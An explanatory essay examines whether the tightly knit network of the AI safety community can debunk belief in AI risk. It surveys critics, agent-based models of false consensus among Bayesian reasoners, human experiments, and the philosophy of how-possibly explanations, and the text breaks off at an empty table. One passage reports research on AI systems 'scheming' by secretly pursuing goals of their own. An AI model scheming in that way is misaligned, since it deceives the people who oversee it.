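# Can network structure debunk belief in AI risk? How-possibly models and their limits

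## What is the network argument against belief in AI risk?

AI risk belief is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence carries a serious chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Believers differ on how large a chance counts as serious. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), a sceptic, cites the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the probability that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three.

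Belief in AI risk began at the margins of academia. Two of its best-known early advocates were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. The belief has since reached the general public. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. In his resignation note, quoted in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan 2026), he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out.

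Some critics attack the content of the belief in AI risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), for instance, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and complained of bold claims with little support. Other critics attack the community that holds the belief. They charge that its members form a small, inward-looking group who fund, cite and befriend one another, and who mistake their agreement with one another for evidence. If that is right, the belief comes from the network, and its merits need little attention. The network argument is this charge set out as premises and a conclusion.

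### What the critics have said

Much of the criticism relies on *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 study in the journal *First Monday* by Shazeda Ahmed, a specialist in AI safety and AI ethics, and her Princeton colleagues Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. An epistemic culture is the way a group produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one, according to a summary of a talk on the research posted by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. These communities share an interest in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now) and the study of existential risk. She says the merged community sustains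 itself through "mutually reinforcing community-building and knowledge production practices". The study examines those practices at four sites: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

In *Episode 101* of the podcast Overthink, an interview about the study, Ahmed described how the parts of the community reinforce one another. Newcomers come from a handful of mostly technical disciplines and read the same few books. They post research on web forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because the matter feels urgent to them. The community also has its own philanthropies, non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations. The pollsters ask the public whether AI will kill everyone and pass the percentages on to journalists and policymakers. A member looking for outside confirmation might therefore end up reading the community's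 own output.

All of this concerns how a belief spreads, and Ahmed and her co-authors did not test whether the belief is true. They say that one has to understand the culture in order to evaluate its claims, but they do not go on to evaluate them. In the same interview, Ahmed called most of the people she had interviewed "very earnest" and agreed with a friend who did not want to discard everything the community was working on. Another of her observations suggests that people in the community do not all think alike, at least at its edges. Speaking to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she described "a tightly clustered community", but said she keeps meeting people in effective-altruist merchandise who tell her that they like the community and do not agree with all of its ideas.

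Some readers have put the study's point more starkly. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, took from an early version the provocative suggestion that AI safety might be a community and not a concept at all. Would-be reformers of the field have also read the study in *First Monday*. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for researchers, credits it with identifying close-knit networks and "potential epistemic monoculture risks", and "potential" accurately describes what Ahmed and her co-authors found.

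The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are harsher. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute DAIR, they trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities) to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres told Hendrix that AI safety as a field "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement", and that people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI today if these ideologies had never existed.

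That is a strong claim about origins but not quite one about networks, since a doctrine can spread through books among people who never meet. Some of the worry is older than effective altruism or longtermism. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024), who also draws on Ahmed's study, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 that the dominance of the machine was coming nearer.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from December 2025, describes a field that depends heavily on donors with ties to effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a leading venue for this research, authors must win the trust of existing members. Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some of them work with, live with and date one another.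 David Krueger, an AI professor, once collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The article concludes that such a bubble lets groupthink be mistaken for truth.

Transformer discloses that its own main funder is also Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes partly from within the field. The criticism is also compatible with believing the danger is real. The article quotes a 2025 paper by researchers who fear that a "tight-knit community" reads too much into signs of AI systems "scheming", that is, secretly pursuing goals of their own. They ask for more rigour because they take the risk seriously.

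Criticism became harsher in 2026. In April, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* faulted the community for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. In September, Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called effective altruism "a dangerous cult", and Duncan examined the community's history to ask whether its alumni deserve public trust on AI. In October, Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* observed that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are "ubiquitous" among both the people building AI and those raising the alarm. All of these points could be correct without settling whether AI is likely to kill anyone.

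### The argument in four steps

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the observation that criticism of this kind gets plenty of room in the media and in opinion pieces, while hardly any scholarly publications develop it with rigour. The network argument is a good example. People gesture at it more often than they state it. Written out, it goes like this:

1. In some computer models of communicating reasoners, a dense network can settle on a false consensus, a state in which all or nearly all members accept the worse of the available theories.
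2. The AI safety community is such a network.
3. So the network explains why its members hold AI risk belief.
4. So AI risk belief lacks support.

Step 1 has named authors in the philosophy of science, Kevin Zollman prominent among them, who built and ran the simulations.

Step 2 also comes from named authors, Ahmed and her colleagues and the journalists who followed them, and few people dispute the broad picture. Even Frazier (2024) concedes the community's existence in the title of *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. The problem is the word "such", which implies that the community is dense in the model's sense. In a model, density is the share of possible ties that exist, and each tie lets one member see another's results. The critics mostly describe friendships, funders, shared houses and shared reading. These may well accompany dense channels of evidence, but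 establishing that would take measurement of the kind that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) attempts with its large-scale analysis of research silos.

Steps 3 and 4 are reconstructions, and so is the chain as a whole. Ahmed comes closest to step 3 when she tells Overthink that much of the recent talk of AI killing us all "comes out of that community", and Torres comes close with the remark about AGI. Both trace the talk to a group of people and their ideas, but not to the pattern of ties within the group, which is all that step 1 is about. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the argument to any of these critics and then refute them with it. The argument still deserves attention because, without something like it, their criticism would count only against the believers' manners or politics and not against the belief itself.

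### What the argument could show

"Lacks support" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them. It can mean that belief in AI risk is false, that the people who hold it are not justified, or only that their agreement counts for less than it seems to.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument. It tries to show that a belief loses support because of how people came to hold it. Such an argument can remove someone's reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, a traveller believes that her train leaves at 9:40 because the departure board shows that time. If a porter tells her that the board froze last night, she loses her reason for the belief but learns nothing about when the train leaves. The porter has given her an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that one's grounds do not support a belief. If the driver had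 told her instead that he was leaving at 10:10, she would have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the belief is false.

A bystander who hears that the board is frozen and concludes that the train does not leave at 9:40 commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by its origin alone. The train may well leave at 9:40, since timetables often stay the same from one day to the next.

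A network account can explain how belief in AI risk spreads between people, but not what drives it. It therefore cannot show by itself that the belief is false. A critic needs evidence about AI to show that.

Whether the story can show that the belief is unjustified depends on what other grounds the believer has. If the traveller has also looked up her train in this morning's printed timetable, the news about the board barely weakens her justification. Likewise, someone who came to believe in AI risk because everyone she admires does could lose much of her justification to a successful debunking, while someone who worked through the technical arguments herself and found them sound would lose less, though she may overrate how much she did on her own. So the story might show that the belief is unjustified for some members of the community but not for others, which is a problem for anyone who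 wants to debunk it wholesale.

The claim about agreement is the most modest and, on the evidence so far, the easiest to defend. If ten travellers all say 9:40 after each asking a different, independent member of staff, and each answer triples the odds on 9:40, the ten answers together multiply the odds by 59,049. If all ten read the same board, their reports together multiply the odds by only three. This holds even if the board is right, because the ten share a source. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's link to effective altruism. Where such links are hidden, an outsider will count more independent voices than there are. But correcting that count does not weaken any of the arguments for the belief.

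The main rival to the network explanation is some commentators' view that AI companies talk of extinction to raise their share prices or to win regulation that suits them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies, among other things, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. This is a good answer to the claim about profit, but it doesn't address the claim that the belief came from a community. Torres could even welcome it, since people who held the belief before there was any profit in it must have got it from somewhere else.

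### Where the argument breaks

The network argument is weakest where it moves from what a dense network *can* do (step 1) to what one particular community *did* (step 3). Step 2 doesn't justify this move, because it only places the community among the things to which the possibility applies. The same reasoning at the station would be that departure boards can freeze, this is a departure board, and so the 9:40 on it is a frozen reading. Even a traveller with good reason to believe that boards of this make freeze quite often would reject that inference and want to know whether this one had frozen.

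Dense networks in the simulations can also settle on the better theory, because their ties spread sound results as fast as misleading ones. Knowing only that a group is tightly knit and that its members agree is therefore not enough to tell whether they settled on the better theory or the worse one. To get to step 3, a critic would need to know who in this community came to the belief, in what order and on what grounds, and whether they would have come to it if they had been less closely tied to one another.

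## How can careful reasoners in a network settle on a false belief, and how often do they?

Step 1 of the network argument rests on a family of simulations that began in economics. Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) used it to represent scientists. It is an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple individuals follow rules and together produce a group outcome. These individuals can all end up with the worse theory even though they have none of the faults that critics find in the AI safety community, such as flattering one another, deferring to others or ignoring bad news.

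### The rules of the model

Imagine a group of doctors who treat the same disease. Treatment A is old and familiar, and it works half the time. Treatment B is new. Every doctor knows that B's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01, but nobody knows which of the two it is. A run of the simulation goes like this:

1. Each doctor starts with a random credence that B is the better treatment. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and here every starting value is equally likely.
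2. Each doctor gives n patients the treatment she thinks better: B if her credence is above 0.5, A if it is below.
3. She counts her successes and learns the counts of the doctors she has ties to.
4. She updates her credence on all the results for B that she has seen. Results for A change nothing, because everyone already knows how well A works.
5. The doctors repeat steps 2 to 4 until either all of them use A or all of them have a credence above 0.9999 that B is better.

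The updating in step 4 follows Bayes' rule, which takes a simple form in terms of odds. The odds are the credence divided by one minus the credence. A success with B is more probable if B is the better treatment, by a factor of (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε), and a failure is less probable by the same factor. Successes and failures therefore cancel one for one, and only the difference between them counts:

new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(successes − failures)

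Suppose there are six doctors, ε is 0.01 and B is better. All six start with a credence of 0.55 (odds of 1.22), so each tries B on ten patients. Five see five successes, which is no evidence either way. The sixth is unlucky and sees only two. Her batch has six more failures than successes, so it multiplies the odds by (0.51/0.49)^−6, or about 0.79. Anyone who learns of her results drops to odds of 0.96, a credence of 0.49.

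In a complete network, where everyone has a tie to everyone else, all six learn of it and switch to A. Nobody uses B any more, so the group gets no further evidence about B and never returns to it, even though it is the better treatment.

In a ring, where each doctor is connected only to the two beside her, the bad batch reaches three people. The other three still have a credence of 0.55 and keep testing B. If one of them sees six successes in ten in the next round, the credence of a neighbour who had given up on B rises back to 0.51, and she starts testing it again.

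With these numbers, the complete network abandons B in the first round if there are 27 or fewer successes among the sixty patients, which happens about 21 percent of the time even though B is better. A doctor in the ring abandons B if there are twelve or fewer successes among the thirty patients she hears about. All six doctors can do so only if there are 24 or fewer successes among all sixty patients, so the chance that the whole ring abandons B in the first round is at most about 6 percent.

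Zollman's illustration uses four researchers with different starting credences that a new treatment is better, the highest being 0.66. The two who favour the new treatment test it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Once everyone has heard both results, even the most hopeful researcher's credence is down to 0.46, and nobody continues testing. If the new treatment is better, this happens 16 percent of the time. If the most hopeful researcher had known only her own result, her credence would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another test.

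These agents are careful only in the sense that they correctly handle the evidence they have. They are short-sighted in gathering it, because they never try an option they currently think is worse just to learn more about it. They also draw no conclusions from a neighbour's choice of treatment, although that choice might be evidence of results they can't see.

### Which mistake can last

Zollman sets up his simulation so that treatment B is better, "unbeknownst to our agents", and then counts how often they find out. Every success rate in this literature depends on someone having stipulated the right answer, which nobody can do in a real dispute. A critic who likens the AI safety community to one of the failed runs has therefore already assumed that the community's theory is the worse one, and the simulation provides no evidence for that assumption.

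The group can also make a lasting mistake in only one direction, by giving up a better option while still uncertain about it. If B is in fact worse, the agents who wrongly favour it keep using it and so keep collecting evidence against it. Zollman notes that when the familiar option is better, the group is guaranteed to settle on it, and the network affects only how long that takes. (Strictly, an agent could by luck become more than 0.9999 confident in B before further evidence corrects her, but for an agent who starts at even odds, the chance of this is at most about one in ten thousand.)

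In 2010, Zollman used a richer version of the model, with research on stomach ulcers as his example. Its agents can consider any success rate between 0 and 1 for each option, so neither option is the safe, familiar one. The asymmetry remains, but in a different form. Agents who overrate an option tend to discover their mistake because they keep testing it, but agents who underrate an option stop testing it and may never discover theirs.

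This is awkward for the network argument. The belief in AI risk most naturally corresponds to B, the new and uncertain hypothesis that a small community decided to pursue. The model then contains no lasting version of the error that critics allege, and a tightly knit group is instead at risk of dropping the worry too soon. Critics could reply that the option the community underrated and stopped testing may be the hypothesis that ordinary engineering will keep advanced AI under control, in which case the trap could apply. They could also reply that research on AI risk seldom produces results that could count against the risk, so the self-correction would fail. Both replies are reasonable, but each is a claim about how this community does research, and someone would have to study the community to establish it.

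### How often simulated groups fail

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each network, with B only slightly better than A (0.501 against 0.5). Depending on the network, groups of six agents learned that B was better in 80 to 90 percent of runs, and denser networks did so less often. Careful reasoners in a very small group therefore settled on a false consensus in 10 to 20 percent of runs.

A little of that failure comes from the agents' starting beliefs rather than their ties. If every agent starts below 0.5, nobody ever tests B. The chance of this is one in 64 with six agents and one in eight with three, which is partly why small groups do badly.

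Among the networks of six, density predicted failure better than any other common measure. The only other measure that added much was clustering, the extent to which an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. Inequality in the number of ties did not correlate with failure. This is a little surprising, because Bala and Goyal had found that an infinitely long line of agents always learns the truth, but may not once it gains a "royal family", a few individuals whose results everyone sees. Zollman, however, found that a complete network, where everyone is equally prominent, did worse than both a ring and a ring with one such central figure.

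He also looked at how the dense groups go wrong. After disappointing results for B, about four times as many agents changed their minds in a complete network as in the most reliable sparse one. When only one agent was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no one testing it in the next round. But when the dense networks succeeded, they were much faster.

In some simulations, sparsely connected groups reach the truth more often than fully connected ones. This is now called the Zollman effect, a name introduced by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, which is also the most damaging test of it. Zollman had written that his ranking of the networks would hold "for any setting of the parameters". Rosenstock and her co-authors reran his simulations with B's success rate between 0.501 and 0.7, groups of four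 to a hundred agents, and batches of one to several thousand trials. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times and compared the ring with the complete network.

With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the gap between the two networks was less than 2 percentage points once B's success rate reached 0.51, and zero from 0.525. An earlier draft, Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), has the same comparison for six agents, with a gap of about 2 points at 0.51 and effectively none from 0.53. In most of the range they explored, agents in both networks almost always settled on the right answer, and those in the ring only took longer.

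How far misleading results spread through a network hardly matters when they are rare, and they become rarer as B's true success rate rises. Suppose that an agent tries B 1,000 times and is misled if she sees fewer than 500 successes. This happens about 46 percent of the time if B's true success rate is 0.501, about 25 percent at 0.51, and about 5 percent at 0.525.

Larger groups do better for a similar reason, since they collect more data in every round. At Zollman's own setting of 0.501, a complete network of a hundred agents converged on the truth in 99.12 percent of runs, and a ring of a hundred did so in every run. The ring was slower, taking 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

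False consensus also happens in larger groups. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, used Zollman's 2010 version with groups of up to 96 agents. The two options had success rates of 0.5 and 0.49, and each agent tried one option once per round. They ran each combination of size and density 1,000 times. With 48 agents and 78 percent of the possible ties in place, everyone had found the better option after 2,000 rounds in roughly three quarters of the runs, and the entire group had picked the worse one in the rest.

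Jonard's model has a failure rate of 25 percent among 48 agents, while Rosenstock's has a rate of less than 1 percent among a hundred. The difference is probably due to batch size. Rosenstock's agents try an option 1,000 times before they reconsider, while Jonard's reconsider after a single try, when a short run of bad luck can still change their minds. Rosenstock and her co-authors found that smaller batches make the Zollman effect larger. The two papers also give their agents different starting beliefs. Whatever the exact cause, how often careful reasoners go wrong together depends on settings the modeller chooses.

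Jonard and colleagues also found that sparse and dense groups can have the same average accuracy but distribute their errors differently. After 2,000 rounds, an average of about 80 percent of the 48 agents were right, both at the lowest possible density and at 78 percent density. In nearly every sparse run, about 80 percent of the agents were right and the rest were wrong. The dense groups nearly always reached unanimity, sometimes on the false belief. So a dense network may leave the typical member no more likely to be wrong and still make it far more likely that everyone is wrong at once.

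The sparsest network was not always the best, either. In groups of twelve or more, accuracy after 2,000 rounds was highest when about 35 percent of the possible ties existed. With 10,000 rounds, the best density was nearer 20 percent, and sparse networks had an advantage in groups of up to twelve instead of eight. When a large group has too few ties, good results take too long to reach everybody. *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2025) describes a rather different simulation, in which people influence one another's opinions, and similarly recommends moderate connectivity with weak clustering.

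### Models in which ties help

The checks so far have changed only the numbers in the model and kept its rules more or less the same. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja distinguishes this kind of check, which modellers call sensitivity analysis, from a more demanding kind that changes the simplifying assumptions themselves. The Zollman effect does worse on the second kind.

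One assumption is that agents never experiment with an option they think is inferior. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman relaxed it in 2016. Their eight agents usually take the option with the better average so far, but with a fixed probability they try the other one. One option always pays 0, and the other pays 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9. When agents seldom explore, those in a ring earn more than those in a complete network. When they explore often, the complete network does better, because somebody is always testing the unpopular option and everyone benefits from hearing the results.

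Rosenstock and colleagues retested this model too, with exploration rates of 5 and 35 percent. As they raised the average payoff of the better option from 1 to 4, or cut the standard deviation to 3, the advantages of both the ring and the complete network shrank. In both models, then, network ties matter mainly when the two options are hard to tell apart.

Stubbornness has much the same effect as exploration. In Zollman's 2010 version, agents with very strong starting beliefs don't abandon an option after one bad batch of results, and the complete network is by far the best for them of the three he compared. Stubborn agents in a ring do badly because each sees too little evidence to change her mind, and they often still disagree after 10,000 rounds. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja instead made their agents cautious by having them wait before switching to a rival theory. Fully connected groups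 could then lose their disadvantage, and in some settings they did better than less connected ones.

Annemarie Borg, Šešelja and their colleagues replaced the slot-machine structure. In their model, a theory is a body of arguments, some of which come under attack, and scientists explore the arguments and look for defences. Better-connected groups tend to be more efficient in this model. A scientist who learns of an objection can look for an answer to it, whereas an agent in Zollman's model can only lower her credence. Much of the dispute over AI risk consists of arguments and objections, so this model may resemble it more closely than Zollman's does, but nobody has tested the resemblance and I would not put much weight on it.

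Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added dishonest agents who want only to sway the group, whatever the truth. Well-connected groups resist these agents better, because honest results from other members dilute the slanted ones.

### Sharing verdicts instead of results

In all the variants descended from Bala and Goyal's model, connected agents share their raw results. Much of what Ahmed and others describe in the AI safety community, such as a shared reading list or admiration for the same few people, looks more like learning what others have concluded. Economists study that kind of learning with a separate family of models, in which people act one after another and see their predecessors' actions but not the evidence behind them.

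*Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three agents. The truth is either "high" or "low", with equal probability. Each agent gets a private signal that is right 90 percent of the time, then announces a guess. An agent who finds both answers equally likely guesses "low". In a star network, the first two agents guess alone and the third sees both guesses. A complete network is the same, except that the second agent sees the first one's guess.

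That one extra tie makes the third agent less accurate. If the first agent says "low", the second will say "low" whatever her own signal is, since a "high" signal only brings her back to even odds. The third agent then learns nothing from the second's guess. If the three signals are low, high and high, the third agent in the star can work out all three and says "high". In the complete network she hears "low" twice and says "low". Over all possible signals, she is right 97.2 percent of the time in the star and 93.6 percent in the complete network. If the agents could see one another's signals instead of their guesses, she would be right equally often in both networks.

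Noguchi and colleagues also show that the complete network can be the best one when some signals are much stronger than others, so it doesn't follow that people should always form their opinions alone. If ten people in a row have said "high" and the eleventh says "low", she must have seen strong evidence. Later agents can infer this only if they know which guesses she was contradicting, and in a complete network they do. As decisive signals become more common, the best arrangement shifts from the star to networks in which a few people guess alone at the start, and then to the complete network. A critic who wants to use this kind of model would therefore need to know how strong the best individual pieces of evidence about AI are, as well as who talks to whom.

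*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) describes a model in which the outcome also depends on what agents share. Each agent considers two rival theories of combustion, the old one that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the modern one that it takes up oxygen. Eight agents mostly see how much gas a burning object absorbs, which both theories predict equally well at the start. Eight others see whether the object gains weight, evidence that strongly favours the oxygen theory. When agents share only what each theory predicts, the first eight drift towards phlogiston and the others favour oxygen, even though the two groups are in contact. When they also share how strongly they favour each theory, both groups settle on oxygen.

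Here, sharing verdicts rescued a group that would otherwise have gone wrong, the opposite of what happened to the third agent above. One reason is that these agents share a degree of support, which preserves much more of the evidence than a bare "high" or "low". In another experiment, sixteen agents in a complete network first came to accept phlogiston on misleading evidence and then, after a delay, gave it up when the evidence changed. These agents kept receiving observations whatever they believed, whereas Zollman's agents have nothing left to learn from once they all abandon B.

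Zollman no longer offers a general rule. In his survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he writes that there is no unequivocal answer even to whether more connections help or hurt reliable belief. He does think that models and experiments give fairly robust conclusions once someone has specified the learning problem.

### Experiments with people

The experiments conflict. In 2008 Winter Mason, Andrew Jones and Robert Goldstone had volunteers in networks search for high-scoring guesses while watching their neighbours' scores. Less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was hard, which fits the simulations. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported a similar result in 2016 from a computer game in which groups of six developed remedies for a virus. Members of fully connected groups copied one another and converged on the same line of development. Partially connected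 groups pursued several lines, which they could later combine, and made more progress.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in 2012. Their groups of sixteen searched a map for hidden oil, on terrain with misleading local peaks that should have favoured poorly connected groups. The better-connected groups still outperformed them because good finds spread faster.

Jonard and colleagues call the evidence from people mixed, and that seems right. Jesse Shore and co-authors found in 2015 that ties encouraged people to gather more varied information but could discourage them from exploring different solutions. Also in 2015, Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson ran experiments in which people made estimates. In one of them, a network with a mixture of local and distant ties did better than the complete network, although the simplest models of opinion-averaging put the complete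 network among the best.

The models in which people see only one another's guesses have firmer support. According to Zollman, laboratory groups largely fail to use all the information their members hold, as the theory predicts. Individuals depart from the theory in two ways that have opposing effects. Some stick to their own evidence when, according to the theory, they should follow the crowd, and this helps everyone who guesses after them. But people also give too much weight to guesses made late in a sequence, even though the later guessers were mostly following the earlier ones.

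These experiments test whether ties reduce exploration, and sometimes the ties do. But none of the experiments reproduces the trap in Zollman's model, in which an option stops yielding evidence once everybody abandons it. They also last for minutes or hours and involve puzzles with a score, so they provide little evidence about a community that argues for twenty years over a question nobody can score.

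### When the effect survives

Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse networks have a real advantage only when the two theories are close in merit, the group is small and each round brings little data, all of which make the evidence thin. The network also generally mattered most in the settings where groups took longest to agree.

Inquiry into AI risk plausibly meets some of these conditions. Observations that clearly favour one side are scarce, and for many years the community was small. This is the strongest support the simulations offer the network argument, since the effect vanishes for easy questions and nobody thinks this question is easy. But the comparison is loose, because no one knows what would correspond to a batch of 1,000 trials, or to a difference in success rate of 0.001, in a debate about future machines. Rosenstock and her co-authors say that the mismatch between such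 simple models and real communities should make us at least somewhat less confident that such network effects regularly happen in practice.

The assumptions about behaviour must also hold. Agents must be quick to abandon a theory that looks slightly worse, and they must not experiment on the side. Most importantly, evidence about a theory must come only from group members who choose to work on it. If outsiders supply evidence regardless of what the group believes, a false consensus can last a while, but it can't cut off the evidence against it.

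Even where all the conditions hold, cutting ties is seldom the best remedy, because it reduces the flow of data when data is scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues instead suggest having researchers who are more stubborn or more exploratory, or requiring more data before rejecting a theory. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare sparser networks with larger groups, stronger starting beliefs, different ways of learning and a few weak ties between clusters. They find that reducing connectivity is one of several ways to make a group more accurate, and that gains in accuracy often require a great deal of time and effort.

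In the basic model, the simplest protection is a single dissenter who keeps testing B no matter what she believes. Her results will eventually convince her neighbours that B is better. They will then test it too and convince their own neighbours, until everyone in the network reaches the truth. This works however dense the network is, as long as no part of it is isolated.

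## What does a how-possibly explanation establish?

The simulations show that careful reasoners can reach a false consensus. Philosophers of science call this a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could have come about. A how-actually explanation also claims that it did come about that way. Step 1 of the network argument is a how-possibly explanation of false consensus in general, while step 3 is a how-actually explanation of one community's belief. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what separates the two, and they still disagree about how much anyone learns from a how-possibly explanation.

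### From Dray to the checkerboard

In 1957 the philosopher William Dray challenged a theory of explanation that Carl Hempel had done much to develop. According to that theory, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and earlier circumstances, which shows that it had to happen. Dray thought that historians sometimes do something more modest. When an event seems impossible to them, they explain it by pointing to a fact that makes it possible after all.

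Suppose a colleague's passport is locked in your desk, and he sends you a photograph of himself in Tokyo. You wonder how he can be there, and then you learn that he has dual nationality and a second passport. That explains how he could make the trip, but not why he did, since many people with two passports stay at home. In *Understanding With Models*, the philosopher of science Verreault-Julien points out that Dray's standard was strict, because the fact that removes the puzzle has to be real. If you knew only that your colleague might have a second passport, you would have what Dray later called a "possible explanation how-possibly".

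Hempel denied that how-possibly explanations were a separate kind of explanation. He held that people need different information depending on what they already believe, but that every explanation has the same logical form. Explanations differ in how well the evidence supports them. A "potential" explanation would account for the event if its premises were true, and with enough evidence the same explanation can become a confirmed one.

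Many later writers used Dray's term but adopted Hempel's view of the idea. David Resnik, for example, wrote in 1991 that how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ only in degree, since empirical support comes in degrees. This view would suit the network argument well, because if a how-possibly explanation is a how-actually explanation with some of its evidence missing, anyone who runs a simulation has already begun to prove that a real community went wrong.

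Patrick Forber, writing about evolutionary biology in 2010, stayed closer to Dray and separated two questions about possibility. The first is whether a process could produce some outcome in an idealised population. The second is whether a known process could have produced it in a particular real population, given what is known about that population. Zollman's simulations address the first question, but a critic of the AI safety community needs an answer to the second.

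How-possibly explanation attracted philosophers of science because they hoped it would make sense of models that are far too simple to be true. A favourite example is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation from the 1970s. Two kinds of agent live on a checkerboard. Each is content if at least 30 percent of its neighbours (three out of eight, for example) are of its own kind, and moves if not. The board ends up segregated, although none of the agents wanted segregation.

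According to Verreault-Julien, this model fits neither Dray's account nor Hempel's. It doesn't fit Dray's because nobody had thought segregation impossible. People were surprised that such mild preferences could cause it, because they had assumed that it took strong prejudice. The model also seems to offer more than Hempel's potential explanation, which can have the right form even if its premises are impossible.

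### "Because" and "possibly because"

Verreault-Julien's own proposal is to look at what each kind of explanation claims. Let p be the fact that needs explaining and q whatever explains it. The two forms are:

- How-actually: p because q.
- How-possibly: it is possible that (p because q).

The how-actually claim that p because q is true only if p and q are both true and q is the reason for p. A how-possibly claim can be true when none of these conditions holds. Whatever happened was possible, so a how-actually claim implies the matching how-possibly claim, but not vice versa. *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) gives the example of the Neanderthals, who may have disappeared because of competition with modern humans or because of changes in their environment. Only one of the many possible explanations is the actual one, though it may combine several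 factors.

On this proposal, the network argument can no longer draw support from Resnik. Someone can have excellent evidence that mild preferences could segregate a city but no evidence that they segregated any particular city, and may even have good evidence that something else did. The evidence then fully supports the claim about what could happen, but it is not partial evidence for the claim about what did happen.

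Zollman's agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule with perfect accuracy, which no human does. Raphael van Riel argued in 2015 that many models describe things that could not exist, so they can't be how-possibly explanations. In *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, Verreault-Julien (2018) replies that a model is only evidence for a claim about what is possible. That claim is about the world, and a model with impossible agents can still give some reason to believe it, though how strong a reason depends on the model.

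### Possible in what sense?

"Possible" has several meanings in these claims, and the network argument sounds stronger or weaker depending on which one the listener has in mind.

Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. This requirement rules out very little. Causal possibility requires that the proposed cause could really produce the effect. Some creationists believe that a single recent flood carved the Grand Canyon, which is logically possible but not causally possible, because such a flood could not have carved it. Verreault-Julien also mentions Rudyard Kipling's story in which the camel gets its hump by saying "Humph!". The story has the form of an explanation, and only a claim of causal possibility would separate it from an account based on natural selection.

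People also say something is possible when they mean that, for all they know, it is true. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, illustrates this sense with the unusual blood clots that some people developed in early 2021 after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. A haematologist said the cause might be the virus that carried the vaccine into the body, an additive or something in the production process, but she didn't know which. All three explanations were possible for all she knew, until later research pointed to the carrier virus.

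Verreault-Julien notices the awkward consequence that the less people know, the more is possible for all they know. A passer-by with no medical training could have ruled out even fewer explanations than the haematologist, but his longer list of possible explanations would not be an achievement.

In this weak sense, it is possible that the network explains why these people believe in AI risk, and it will remain possible for all anyone knows until someone traces how they came to their belief. It is also possible in this sense that they came to it because the arguments are good. A critic who wants to say something more informative has to claim that dense communication could really produce this belief, which raises the question of when it could.

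### Three classes of explanation

Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?*, classifies simulations by what their users know about the conditions under which the result holds. These include the size of the community, how its members communicate and how they decide which theory to pursue. She uses "knowledge" to mean roughly a well-justified belief. The table applies her three classes to the claim that dense communication caused a false consensus.

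| Class | What it claims | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
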